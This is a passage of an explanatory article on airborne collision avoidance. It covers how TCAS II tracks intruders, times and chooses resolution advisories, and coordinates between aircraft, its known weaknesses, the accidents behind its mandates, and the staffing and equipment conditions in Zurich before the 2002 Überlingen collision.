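# Airborne collision avoidance from TCAS to ACAS X, and the Überlingen collision

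## What does an airborne collision avoidance system do, and what other protections surround it?

An airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) is onboard equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks possible within the next half minute or so, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. ACAS is the generic international name. Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), specifically TCAS II. A simpler version, TCAS I, warns of traffic but does not propose manoeuvres, and "TCAS" nearly always means TCAS II. A successor family, ACAS X, draws its advice from tables that its designers computed in advance. Katz (2025), in an overview of the field, counts both TCAS and ACAS X among the solutions that regulators have accepted.

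The system is a last resort. Other protections, starting with the air traffic controller, normally resolve a conflict long before the system has to act.

### How controllers keep aircraft apart

In controlled airspace, a controller authorizes each airliner's route and altitude, which together are called its clearance. The controller follows the traffic on radar and changes clearances by radio, for example by giving one aircraft a new heading or telling another to level off earlier. For most of a flight, the cleared altitude is a flight level, given in hundreds of feet, so flight level 360 means 36,000 ft. Altimeters work from air pressure, and at flight levels every crew uses the same standard setting (1013.2 hPa). Unusual weather therefore shifts all the aircraft in an area together and leaves the vertical gaps between them roughly intact.

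The minimum gap between aircraft is usually three to five miles horizontally or 1000 ft vertically, according to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007). Either is enough by itself, so one airliner may pass directly over another with 1000 ft between them. At cruising speed, the horizontal gap leaves little time. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute and cover five miles in about 19 seconds.

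The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, sorts the protections against collision into three layers. EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, summarises them in its *ACAS Guide* (2025). The first layer, strategic conflict management, mostly happens before aircraft meet. Planners design routes and altitude bands to keep streams of traffic apart, for example by putting eastbound and westbound aircraft at different altitudes, and they limit how many flights enter a region at once. The second layer is separation provision, in which controllers keep aircraft apart minute by minute. The third, collision avoidance, is for when both of these fail, and it has a ground-based part and an airborne part.

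On the ground, a computer system called short-term conflict alert (STCA) compares radar tracks and sounds an alarm at the controller's desk when two aircraft are about to come too close. The controller then has to notice the alarm, work out a remedy and pass it on by voice, over a radio channel on which only one person can speak at a time. *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from CANSO, the trade association of air traffic service providers, lists controllers, pilots, the radio, STCA and TCAS as barriers that interact in the busy airspace around airports. It argues that counting breaches of the rules does not capture how well these barriers work together. An earlier workshop on both ACAS and STCA helped prompt EUROCONTROL's *Performance and safety Aspects of Short-term Conflict Alert* (2010).

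In the air, TCAS and the pilots' own lookout protect against collision. "See and avoid", the practice of scanning the sky and steering clear of other aircraft, is as old as flying. It can fail in bad visibility, but a pilot may also see the other aircraft too late, or misjudge its motion and turn the wrong way, and the other pilot may manoeuvre at the same moment and undo the escape. EUROCONTROL lists providence as a further protection after the three layers.

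### Transponders

TCAS relies on transponders rather than an ordinary radar of its own. Transponders are radio units that reply automatically to coded interrogations, and aircraft carried them for ground radar long before TCAS existed. A Mode A transponder replies with only an identifying code. Mode C adds the aircraft's altitude. Mode S adds a unique 24-bit address, so an interrogator can contact one aircraft without triggering replies from all its neighbours. Mode S can also carry data messages.

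About once a second, TCAS interrogates nearby transponders on 1030 MHz and listens for replies on 1090 MHz. The delay before a reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply contains the altitude. Because ground radars use the same two frequencies, the rules limit how much radio traffic TCAS may generate. The aim is that no transponder is occupied for more than 2% of its available time by all the TCAS units near it.

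The protection TCAS provides against another aircraft, the "intruder", depends on that aircraft's equipment, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its 2011 booklet on TCAS. If the intruder has just a Mode A transponder, TCAS can only warn that traffic is near, because it has no altitude data for the intruder. If the intruder has Mode C or Mode S, TCAS can also propose a climb or descent, whether or not the intruder has TCAS. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate over the Mode S link which aircraft goes up and which goes down. TCAS provides no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

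That last gap contributed to a fatal collision on 29 September 2006, when a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet, both with TCAS, flew towards each other at the same altitude over Mato Grosso in Brazil. The Embraer's transponder had stopped operating without its crew knowing. The Boeing's TCAS therefore could not detect the Embraer, and the Embraer's own TCAS, which cannot run without a transponder, had gone into standby. The Embraer landed, but all 154 people on the Boeing died.

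### Traffic advisories and resolution advisories

TCAS issues two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory (TA) comes first, between 20 and 48 seconds before the predicted collision, depending on altitude. The crew hears "traffic, traffic", and the intruder's symbol on the cockpit display turns into a solid yellow circle. The pilots then look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible second alert. They must not manoeuvre in response to a TA, because the bearing and vertical speed shown on the display are too imprecise.

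If the situation gets worse, the system issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to the pilot, 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. A voice announces, for example, "climb, climb", and the vertical speed display shows the rates to fly in green and the rates to avoid in red. For an ordinary climb RA, the target is 1500 ft per minute. Other RAs only forbid a manoeuvre, such as a descent. On most aircraft the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. RAs are always vertical because the bearing measurement is not accurate enough to choose between left and right. The system calculates them starting from the estimated time to closest approach.

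Some RAs occur when aircraft are passing safely, and usually only one of the two crews receives one. According to EUROCONTROL, in about 80% of cases only one of two TCAS-equipped aircraft receives an RA, and in 16% both do; the remaining 4% are RAs against aircraft without TCAS. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where Kuchar and Drumm worked, monitored the airspace around Boston for about 190 days in 2005 and 2006 and recorded 1,725 RAs, roughly one in every 116 flight hours. The rate in comparable European airspace was typically a tenth of that. Kuchar and Drumm attribute part of the difference to American practice in good weather, when controllers may let pilots keep clear of each other by sight. Aircraft then pass safely at distances that still trigger TCAS.

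### Why the airborne system does not depend on the ground

TCAS sends its own interrogations, does its own calculations and needs neither ground equipment nor the aircraft's navigation system. Its designers chose not to use the controller's radar picture because a safeguard that drew its data from the control centre would stop working in some of the failures it exists to cover. The airline industry began work on the idea in 1955 to remedy the limits of both lookout and air traffic control. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), Congress later wanted a safety net independent enough to protect against errors by both controllers and pilots.

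TCAS is not completely independent of ground radar, because both depend on the transponder. A wrong altitude in the transponder's replies can mislead the controller and TCAS.

Independence also limits TCAS, which receives no information about storms, the controller's instructions, or an agreement between two crews to keep each other in sight. Kuchar and Drumm cite these gaps as a major reason regulators certified TCAS only as an advisory system, leaving the final decision to the pilots.

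### The accidents behind the mandates

On 30 June 1956 a Douglas DC-7 and a Lockheed Super Constellation collided over the Grand Canyon while flying around weather, killing 128 people. Neither crew had seen the other. The accident led airlines and authorities to take airborne protection seriously, but the technology was inadequate for two decades. Prototypes of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters but would have produced many needless alarms near busy airports. They also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment.

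The Beacon Collision Avoidance System of the mid-1970s removed the second difficulty by using the transponders that airliners and many light aircraft already had. On 25 September 1978, a Boeing 727 and a Cessna collided over San Diego, killing 144 people, seven of them on the ground. The Boeing's crew had failed to keep the visual separation their clearance required, and the Cessna had left its cleared path. In 1981 the FAA decided to develop the beacon system into TCAS. On 31 August 1986 a small Piper strayed into controlled airspace over Cerritos, California, and collided with a DC-9, killing 82 people, 15 of them on the ground. Neither crew could see the other because of the geometry of the encounter.

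Congress passed a law the next year requiring turbine-engined civil aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats to carry TCAS II in US airspace. After an extension of the deadline, the requirement took full effect on 30 December 1993. Europe followed on 1 January 2000, for turbine aircraft above 15,000 kg or with more than 30 seats, and in 2005 lowered the limits to 5,700 kg or 19 seats. The weight limit brought in freighters, which a rule based on passenger seats leaves out. ICAO required carriage worldwide from 2003, partly because of the 1996 collision of a Boeing 747 and an Ilyushin 76 near Charkhi Dadri in India, which killed 349 people. Neither aircraft had TCAS or was required to have it.

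### How much protection TCAS gives

Mid-air collisions are too rare to show how well a collision avoidance system works, so safety studies count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead. Kuchar and Drumm put the collision rate for jet transports at about one in 100 million flight hours, a tenth of what it was around 1970. They credit that fall to better surveillance and procedures in general, so it doesn't measure the effect of TCAS alone. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same moment, so close that only luck prevents an accident.

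The usual measure of benefit is the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Suppose that 10,000 simulated encounters produce 200 NMACs when no aircraft has TCAS. Running the same encounters with TCAS produces 14. Ten of these are original NMACs that TCAS failed to prevent. In the other four, the aircraft would have missed each other without TCAS, but the response to an RA brought them together. The risk ratio is 14 divided by 200, or 0.07. A ratio of 1 would mean that the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 would mean that it increases the risk.

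According to a broad estimate in the FAA's booklet, TCAS induces some near mid-air collisions (NMACs) but reduces the total to less than a tenth of what it would have been without TCAS, a risk ratio below 0.1.

In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of European airspace, the protection TCAS gave depended heavily on how the crews responded. The laboratory built a statistical model from close encounters found in thousands of hours of radar recordings. It then drew random encounters from the model and simulated each one with and without TCAS from identical starting conditions, using flight-certified TCAS software. When both aircraft had TCAS and both crews responded properly, the risk ratio was about 0.02, a fiftyfold reduction. When one of the two crews did not respond, it rose to 0.23. The work also suggested that without TCAS, Europe could expect a mid-air collision about every three years.

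These are model results from an institution that helped to develop TCAS, and the 0.02 applies only to the most favourable case, in which both aircraft are equipped and both crews respond promptly. Real crews respond more slowly and less uniformly. Still, the direction of the result is hard to doubt. The gap between 0.02 and 0.23 matters as much as either number, because a crew that does not follow its RA may have a reason. TCAS computes its advice without reference to the controller's clearance, so an RA can instruct a crew to climb just after the controller has told them to descend, as happened over Überlingen in Germany in 2002. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the controller, the pilots or the airborne system has final authority, since the crew will have only seconds to act.

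## How does TCAS decide when to warn a crew and which way to send it?

About once a second, TCAS runs the same series of tests on each aircraft that might become a threat. The tests estimate how soon the two aircraft will be closest and whether they will then be near each other in altitude. If the results meet stored thresholds for a resolution advisory (RA), TCAS calculates how much vertical separation a climb and a descent would each give. It chooses a direction, then the mildest instruction in that direction that gives enough separation. The FAA booklet describes these steps for version 7.1 of the software, whose standard dates from 2008.

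### Tracking the other aircraft

For each intruder, TCAS needs the range, the altitude, and the rate at which each is changing. It gets the range and altitude from the transponder's replies but has to estimate the two rates by comparing successive replies, so the rates are less certain. Transponders report altitude in steps of 25 or 100 ft. With 100 ft steps, an intruder climbing at 500 ft per minute seems level for 12 seconds and then seems to jump 100 ft. Software filters smooth these jumps into a steady estimate of vertical speed, but the estimate lags when an aircraft suddenly starts to climb or descend. Kuchar and Drumm warn that this lag can lead to an RA of the wrong direction or strength. To limit such errors, TCAS delays an RA while the intruder's track is very uncertain.

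TCAS interrogates a distant Mode S aircraft once every five seconds, then once a second as a traffic advisory (TA) becomes possible. The standard requires reliable tracking out to 14 nautical miles (NM). At 1200 knots, the highest closing speed the design covers, two aircraft take 42 seconds to close that distance, which is longer than any resolution advisory (RA) threshold. Some units reduce radio traffic further by following distant aircraft through ADS-B, the position an aircraft broadcasts from its own satellite navigation. They check this position with an interrogation once a minute, or every ten seconds once the aircraft is near in either range or altitude. When it is near in both, they interrogate every second again, so every advisory still relies on TCAS's own measurements.

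### Tau, the estimated time to closest approach

TCAS measures urgency by time rather than distance. Five miles is plenty of room between two aircraft flying the same way at almost the same speed, but very little between head-on jets. The FAA credits John Morrell of Bendix, an avionics manufacturer, with the idea of dividing the range by the closing speed. The result, tau, is the time until the two aircraft would meet if they kept closing at the same rate. At 10 NM and a closing speed of 600 knots, tau is 60 seconds.

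Tau works poorly when aircraft close slowly. Suppose two jets fly on nearly parallel tracks 1 NM apart and drift together at 60 knots. Tau is again 60 seconds, and it would not fall to 35 seconds until they were less than 0.6 NM apart. If one of them turned towards the other before then, there might be no time left for a warning. TCAS therefore uses a modified tau:

modified tau = −(r² − D²) / (r × range rate)

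Here r is the range and D is a fixed distance that depends on altitude. The range rate is negative while the aircraft are closing, so the minus sign makes the result positive. When r is much larger than D, the D² term has little effect and modified tau nearly equals ordinary tau. As r approaches D, modified tau falls to zero, and TCAS sets it to zero at any shorter range. An intruder inside D therefore passes the range test however slowly it is closing.

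Kuchar (2006) explains in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation* that the formula allows for an intruder that accelerates towards the TCAS aircraft at a sustained one-third of g, the acceleration of gravity. The published values of D for RAs fit this assumption. Starting from rest, an aircraft accelerating at that rate covers 0.55 NM in 25 seconds and 1.08 NM in 35 seconds. At the altitudes where TCAS uses RA thresholds of 25 and 35 seconds, D is 0.55 NM and 1.10 NM respectively.

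Neither version of tau shows whether the aircraft will meet. While two aircraft are still distant, the range between them shrinks at nearly the same rate whether they will pass three miles apart or collide. Version 7.0 of TCAS, from the late 1990s, added a filter that combines range with bearing and suppresses the RA when the sideways gap will clearly be large. The bearing is too rough for choosing a turn but can be good enough to rule out a collision.

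### The vertical test

An intruder that passes the range test may still be a safe distance above or below, so TCAS also tests altitude. It divides the vertical gap by the speed at which the gap is shrinking to get a vertical tau. This has the same weakness as ordinary tau when the gap shrinks slowly, so TCAS also uses a fixed altitude limit. An intruder becomes a threat if it passes the range test and either its vertical tau is below the threshold or the vertical gap is within the fixed limit.

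TCAS also has to estimate the vertical gap at closest approach, but the exact time of closest approach is uncertain. It treats modified tau as the earliest possible time and ordinary tau as the latest. Kuchar calls the time between them the critical interval. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and uses the smaller of the vertical gaps at the start and end of this interval. If the paths cross in altitude during the interval, it counts the gap as zero.

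### Thresholds that change with altitude

Longer thresholds give crews more time but produce more needless alerts, particularly near airports, where aircraft fly slowly and close together. TCAS therefore uses shorter thresholds at low altitude. It switches between them automatically, using the height above the ground at the lowest levels and pressure altitude higher up. These are the FAA's values for version 7.1:

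| Own altitude | TA threshold | RA threshold | D for an RA | Altitude limit for an RA | Vertical separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1000 ft above ground | 20 s | no RAs | – | – | – |
| 1000–2350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 NM | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 2350–5000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 NM | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 5000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 NM | 600 ft | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 NM | 600 ft | 400 ft |
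| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 NM | 700 ft | 600 ft |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 NM | 800 ft | 700 ft |

The last column shows the vertical gap that an RA should achieve at closest approach. TCAS uses it to choose the RA once the intruder has become a threat. TAs use larger values of D, up to 1.30 NM.

### The timing at Überlingen

These rules can be checked against the data recorded before the Überlingen collision. A Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were both cruising at 36,000 ft, where the thresholds were 48 seconds for a TA and 35 seconds for an RA. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, the Boeing's TCAS issued a TA at 21:34:42 and an RA at 21:34:56.

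| Time (UTC) | Range | Tau | Modified tau | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:32 | 11.97 NM | 59 s | – | – |
| 21:34:42 (TA) | 9.94 NM | 49.1 s | 48.2 s | 48 s |
| 21:34:56 (RA) | 7.11 NM | 35.1 s | 34.3 s | 35 s |

The range fell by 2.03 NM in the first ten seconds and by 2.83 NM in the next fourteen. Both figures give a closing speed of about 0.2 NM per second, or roughly 730 knots. At that speed, the range of 9.94 NM at the TA gives a tau of about 49 seconds, and the range of 7.11 NM at the RA gives about 35 seconds. Modified tau was only slightly lower, because D matters little when aircraft close this fast.

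The results agree with the published thresholds to within a second. Modified tau was about 35.3 seconds one second before the RA, so the RA came with the first one-second update below the threshold. At the TA, modified tau was slightly above the 48-second threshold, which rounding in the recorded times can explain. The aircraft met the vertical test because they were at the same altitude, which put them within the fixed limit whatever their vertical speeds.

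The forecast time was also accurate. Based on tau at the RA, the aircraft would meet at 21:35:31, and they collided at 21:35:32. Both had been descending for some time by then, but that hardly affected their horizontal closing speed.

### Choosing climb or descend

When an intruder becomes a threat, TCAS first chooses the sense of the RA (up or down). It extends the intruder's path in a straight line to closest approach. It then calculates two paths for its own aircraft, a standard climb and a standard descent, and compares the vertical gap each would produce.

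Both calculations assume that the crew takes five seconds to take in the alert, disconnect the autopilot and start the manoeuvre. The aircraft is then assumed to accelerate vertically at 0.25 g until it reaches 1500 ft per minute, which takes about three seconds more. Starting from level flight, this response would put the aircraft about 710 ft higher or lower after 35 seconds. That is enough to meet the 600 ft target at cruising altitude, even if the intruder starts at the same height and stays there. Each further second of delay reduces the height change by 25 ft.

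Pilots do not always respond to an RA as TCAS assumes. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew disconnected the autopilot about two seconds after the RA, sooner than in the standard response, but then pushed the nose down more gently, at about 0.1 g. The aircraft reached a descent rate of 1500 ft per minute about 14 seconds after the RA, compared with about eight seconds for the standard response. When Kuchar and Drumm examined responses to climb RAs around Boston, only 13% met the assumed delay and vertical rate. Many pilots climbed, but more slowly or later. TCAS repeats its calculations during the encounter and can issue a stronger RA, but it chooses the first one by assuming the standard response.

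TCAS chooses a sense that crosses the intruder's altitude only if the other sense would not give the separation in the last column of the table. Crossing is risky if either aircraft then does something unexpected. Suppose that at 30,000 ft staying below the intruder would leave 650 ft between the aircraft, and climbing through its altitude would leave 800 ft. TCAS tells the crew to stay below, even though that gap is smaller, because 650 ft exceeds the required 600 ft.

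Some aircraft cannot climb at 1500 ft per minute near their maximum altitude, or with flaps and landing gear extended. The installer can set TCAS to rule out climb RAs in those conditions. If a descent would not provide enough separation, TCAS then looks for a weaker upward instruction, such as "do not descend".

### Choosing the weakest sufficient instruction

TCAS then chooses the strength of the RA. It calculates the result of each instruction in the chosen sense, again with the five-second delay, and picks the one that changes the flight path least while still achieving the required separation. Kuchar and Drumm give the example of an aircraft descending at 1000 ft per minute that needs 400 ft of separation from an intruder below. From weakest to strongest, the options are to limit the descent to 2000, 1000 or 500 ft per minute, "don't descend", and "climb". The weakest that gives 400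 ft is the 500 ft per minute limit. If the intruder were 100 ft higher, TCAS would choose "don't descend", and if it were 200 ft higher, "climb". Version 7.1 would present the 500 ft per minute limit to the crew as "level off", after some pilots had misread the older wording.

A weaker RA keeps the aircraft closer to its clearance and makes a conflict with a third aircraft less likely. An early analysis of radar data found that 90% of RAs needed a vertical displacement of less than 300 ft. In service, crews often deviated much further and disrupted controllers' work, which was one reason for version 7.0.

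That version also changed the first RA for two TCAS aircraft that are still well apart and approaching each other vertically, one climbing and the other descending. Earlier versions often issued a climb RA to the descending crew. Most pilots ignored these RAs, and controllers found them disruptive when crews complied. TCAS now starts with an RA that limits vertical speed, because both crews probably intend to level off at adjacent altitudes. It issues a stronger RA if they do not respond or if either aircraft accelerates towards the other.

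Occasionally there is more than one threat at a time, and TCAS works out an RA for each intruder separately. If the RAs all have the same sense, it issues the strongest. If they conflict, it uses further rules to produce a compromise, which may combine "do not climb" with "do not descend" and may not give full separation from every intruder.

### Coordinating two equipped aircraft

If both aircraft have TCAS II, they must not choose the same sense. While its RA lasts, each unit sends the other a message over the Mode S link once a second to restrict what the other may choose. For example, a unit that has selected a climb limits the other to downward RAs, but the other unit still calculates how strong its own RA should be.

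Usually one of the two units declares a threat slightly before the other. It selects its sense from the geometry alone and sends its message, and the second unit then takes the opposite sense. If both declare a threat at the same moment, they may select the same sense before either receives the other's message. In that case, the unit with the lower 24-bit Mode S address keeps its sense, and the other changes. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler arrangement, in which the aircraft with the lower address always chooses first. In the FAA's fuller account, the address determines the initial sense only when the two choices conflict.

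Coordination guarantees that the two instructions are compatible, but not that both crews follow them. Under version 7.0, each unit kept calculating as if its own pilots were complying, and one of the crews over Überlingen was not. Version 7.1 added logic to recognise when an aircraft moves against its RA.

### Strengthening, weakening and "clear of conflict"

TCAS keeps recalculating the separation after it has issued an RA. If the intruder manoeuvres and the predicted gap becomes too small, TCAS strengthens the instruction. A limit on vertical speed may become a stricter limit, a climb or a descent, and a climb at 1500 ft per minute may become "increase climb", with a target of 2500. For these later instructions, TCAS assumes that the pilot responds within 2.5 seconds and accelerates at 0.35 g. Less time remains by then, but the pilot is already flying by hand and watching the RA display.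 At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew received "increase descent" 14 seconds after the first RA, and ten seconds later the aircraft was descending at about 2600 ft per minute. In some conditions, TCAS can also reverse the sense.

If a climb or descent produces the required separation before the closest point, TCAS weakens the RA to "do not descend" or "do not climb", which the crew hears as "level off". This stops the aircraft from moving further from its cleared altitude than necessary. Analyses of recorded data and simulator trials have shown that pilots often overlook the change or prefer to wait until the encounter is over.

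The RA ends when the range starts to increase, or earlier if the filter for sideways distance shows that the aircraft will pass well apart. The crew then hears "clear of conflict" and returns promptly to its clearance, unless the controller gives a new one.

### Limits near the ground

TCAS has no information about terrain, so it restricts its instructions at low altitude. Less than 1450 ft above the ground, it does not tell a crew to increase a descent, and below 1100 ft it does not tell them to descend at all. An aircraft descending at 2500 ft per minute from 1450 ft would reach the ground in 35 seconds. If a descend RA is already displayed when the aircraft passes 1100 ft, TCAS changes it to "do not climb". Below about 1000 ft it issues no RAs, and below about 500 ft it makes no voice announcements.

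According to Kuchar and Drumm, TCAS stops issuing RAs near the ground to avoid conflicts with terrain and to cut needless alerts at a stage of flight when aircraft are often close together. TCAS also ignores aircraft on the ground to cut needless alerts. A Mode S transponder indicates whether its aircraft is on the ground. If an aircraft has only a Mode C transponder, TCAS estimates the height of the terrain from its own altimeters and treats the aircraft as being on the ground if it is less than 360 ft above that height. Warnings of terrain or windshear (a sudden change of wind) take priority over TCAS announcements.

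### What fixed rules handle badly

Katz and colleagues trace several weaknesses of TCAS to its design as a large set of if-then rules applied to straight-line forecasts. The rules use a single best estimate of each aircraft's position and speed, and do not account for how likely other values are or what else the aircraft might do.

A routine level-off can trigger a TCAS warning. Suppose one jet is cruising at 33,000 ft while another climbs at 2000 ft per minute, cleared to level off at 32,000 ft. When the climbing jet is 1167 ft below the other, its vertical tau is 35 seconds. If the range is also short enough, TCAS treats the climbing jet as a threat, although it is about to level off with the normal 1000 ft of separation. At 1500 ft per minute, vertical tau would not fall to 35 seconds until the gap was 875 ft, and the climbing jet would level off before then.

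This helps to explain the international advice to keep vertical speed at 1500 ft per minute or less in the last 2000 ft before the assigned altitude. Many crews let the autopilot fly the last part of a climb or descent at a higher rate, which saves fuel. Designers have also added rules that delay the RA to the level aircraft by up to five seconds, so that TCAS can detect the other aircraft starting to level off. According to the FAA, such RAs still occur.

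Dense traffic causes more needless alerts. The original design allowed for up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within five miles, the highest density planners expected over the following 20 years. Katz and colleagues say that these assumptions suited the 1990s, but that needless alerts have become frequent as traffic has grown.

The distance D adds to the problem on parallel approaches. At low altitude it is 0.20 or 0.35 NM, about 1200 or 2100 ft, and some parallel runways are closer together than that. Two aircraft landing side by side can set off an RA even though they are in no danger, just when their crews are busiest. In the Boston recordings, a number of RAs occurred along the approaches to a pair of parallel runways. Shortening D would remove some of these alerts, but D protects against an aircraft that suddenly turns towards its neighbour.

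Changes to the rules can also have effects that are hard to predict. According to Katz and colleagues, changing a single parameter can shift both the collision risk and the alert rate, so even small changes need extensive analysis. Modified tau, for example, simplifies a more complicated equation, and Kuchar reports that at low closing speeds it can underestimate the time to a collision by more than 20 seconds. At a range of 1.1 NM and a closing speed of 500 ft per second (about 300 knots), ordinary tau is 13 seconds and modified tau is zero. TCAS then checks the vertical gap over a 13-second interval, whereas the exact equation would give a quarter of a second. If the two paths cross in altitude during those 13 seconds, TCAS predicts no vertical separation, even if one aircraft will be well above the other when they pass.

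The error can cause TCAS to issue the wrong instruction. In one of Kuchar's simulations, TCAS instructed the crew to descend, the intruder also descended, and the encounter ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). With the exact equation, TCAS instructed the crew to climb through the intruder's altitude, and the aircraft passed safely.

Ken Carpenter, an expert involved in the standards work, had proposed a better formula in 1998. The standards group rejected it on his own recommendation because the change would have delayed installing TCAS on aircraft and might have disrupted other parts of the logic. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University revived the idea in 2005 and worked out the exact equation, and Carpenter offered a simpler alternative in January 2006. Lincoln Laboratory then simulated 200,000 encounters in each of five altitude layers for every combination of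 formula, equipment and pilot response.

When the intruder had no TCAS, the new formulas greatly reduced the risk in the highest layer, but that layer counted for only 0.4% of the weighted total. They increased the risk in three of the four lower layers, and the weighted total was slightly worse. If both crews responded as assumed, the choice of formula made almost no difference. Groups in the United States and France, using other models of the traffic, also found that the exact equation made the overall result worse.

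Kuchar thought his model exaggerated how often slow encounters of this kind occur. Nobody had identified one in actual operations, though he noted that they might go unnoticed until someone looked for them. In the highest layer, if the intruder's crew ignored its RA, the risk ratio was above 1 with every formula, so TCAS increased the risk. Kuchar concluded that the results did not justify adopting any of the proposals. The existing formula still had a known flaw, and nobody had found a robust way to correct it.

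## What happened over Überlingen on 1 July 2002?

At 21:35:32 UTC (23:35 local time) on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154M and a Boeing 757 collided at 34,890 ft north of Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. The Tupolev was Bashkirian Airlines flight 2937, a charter from Moscow to Barcelona with nine crew and 60 passengers, most of them children going on holiday. The Boeing was DHL flight 611, a cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots aboard. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

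Both aircraft were in German airspace but under the control of Zurich, because Germany had delegated this area to Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company. BFU reconstructed the flights from both aircraft's data and voice recorders, stored TCAS data, radar tracks and Zurich's radio recordings. Times below are in UTC, as in BFU's reconstruction.

### How both aircraft came to be at 36,000 ft

The Boeing's crew first called Zurich at 21:21:50, at 26,000 ft. The controller gave them a direct route to a radio beacon near Stuttgart and cleared them to climb to 32,000 ft. They asked for 36,000 ft, which he approved about four minutes later, and they reached that level at 21:29:50. Twenty-one seconds later, the Tupolev's crew first called Zurich and reported that they were also at 36,000 ft. The aircraft were still about 64 NM apart, on courses that crossed at right angles.

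The controller did not notice the conflict. BFU says that if he had, he would have told the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 ft, the level already planned for a later part of their route.

The controller had little to alert him apart from the radar picture. Controllers in Zurich also had a paper strip for each flight, which listed the points on the route, the expected times and the altitude. The strips for these two flights had no reporting point in common, and both crews were flying direct routes that no longer matched their strips, so he could detect the conflict only by comparing the strips with the radar.

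BFU calculated that the controller had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend. The message would take a few seconds and a normal descent of 1000 ft about a minute, so the aircraft would have been 1000 ft apart vertically by 21:34:56, when the horizontal distance between them fell to 7 NM, the minimum in force in Zurich that night. The deadline came three and a half minutes after the Tupolev's first call, and the controller gave the instruction one minute late.

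### The control room in Zurich

Two controllers and two assistants were on the night shift. The supervisor and the system manager, who looked after the technical equipment, went home at about 21:00, and the controllers took over part of their duties. At about 21:15 one controller went to rest in a lounge, where he would normally have stayed until traffic picked up in the morning. The lounge was out of earshot, so his colleague could reach him only by telephone. One assistant left about ten minutes later. The remaining controller was now planning the traffic, talking to all the aircraft and supervising the room. The other assistant could help with routine tasks but was not qualified to control traffic.

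Zurich had once scheduled three controllers for the night, so that two could work while the third took a break. When a staff shortage reduced the shift to two, the long breaks continued, and one controller worked alone. No written rule allowed this, but management had known about it and tolerated it for years.

Zurich had a written procedure for a single controller working during the day. It required a supervisor to check the workload and a second controller to be available in time to help. Neither condition was met at night. The Swiss aviation authority and accident investigators had already voiced concern about the daytime procedure after two incidents in which aircraft came too close to each other.

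#### The radar and the conflict alert

Technicians were changing how Zurich divided its upper airspace into sectors, a job scheduled to start at 21:00 and last about six hours. Five or six of them worked in the control room. From 21:13 they ran the controller's radar displays in fallback mode, in which a simpler computer generated the picture. That mode did not automatically match new radar targets with flight plans, and the minimum horizontal separation rose from 5 NM to 7 NM.

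Fallback mode also removed the visual short-term conflict alert (STCA). The controller knew about the larger separation but not about the missing alert. BFU estimates that the alert would have appeared on both of his screens about two and a half minutes before the collision. That was about 45 seconds before the deadline for a normal descent, so he would have had time to separate the aircraft before either crew received an RA.

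An audible alert still worked, but it sounded only once, at 21:35:00, when the aircraft came within 6.5 NM of each other. The controller had already told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and nobody in the room heard the alert. The BFU found no technical fault, and considered an alert at that distance of little use when aircraft close so fast.

The controller's screen was also missing a distance scale that Zurich had introduced after an incident in May 2001. In that incident the same controller, also working alone, misjudged the separation needed for one aircraft to cross another's altitude. BFU considered him competent and saw the similarity between the two events as a weakness of the system, because nobody else was there to notice an error.

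#### The telephones

The technicians also needed to switch off the main telephone system, which linked Zurich directly to neighbouring control centres. The controller refused at first because he needed it, but agreed a few minutes later when the departing system manager asked again and assured him that the lines would be back in about 15 minutes and that a backup was available. After 21:23 he had only the backup, which then developed a fault. Zurich's manual required somebody to warn the neighbouring centres but did not assign the job, and nobody did it.

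BFU found that the written notices about the work did not explain its effects on the controllers. The notices mentioned fallback mode without explaining what it would remove, and they did not mention the telephones. Neither controller had read them, though BFU thought this made little difference. An additional system manager and a technical expert were there to help, but nobody had told the controller their role, and he took the expert for another technician.

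#### The late arrival

An Aero Lloyd Airbus A320 was running late into Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport whose approaches Zurich controlled. Neither controller had known about the flight when one of them left to rest. The approach used a separate radio frequency and a radar display set to a different scale, so the remaining controller opened a second workstation beside his own. The BFU describes him moving between the two on his rolling chair. The FAA's training account of the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, gives the distance as ten feet.

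The controller was using loudspeakers and table microphones, because a headset would have connected him to only one workstation. Crews on one frequency could not hear those on the other and sometimes called him at the same time. Zurich's manual required controllers to give an aircraft on approach their undivided attention. The BFU concluded that the work needed at least two controllers.

The controller also had to tell the tower at Friedrichshafen that the Airbus was coming. He tried seven times to get through on the faulty backup telephone. He asked an assistant to find another number, which did not work either, and considered passing the message through Munich. In the end he asked the Airbus's crew to call Friedrichshafen themselves. The controller did not know about a mobile telephone at the supervisor's desk, and an assistant who did know did not mention it.

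### The calls from Karlsruhe

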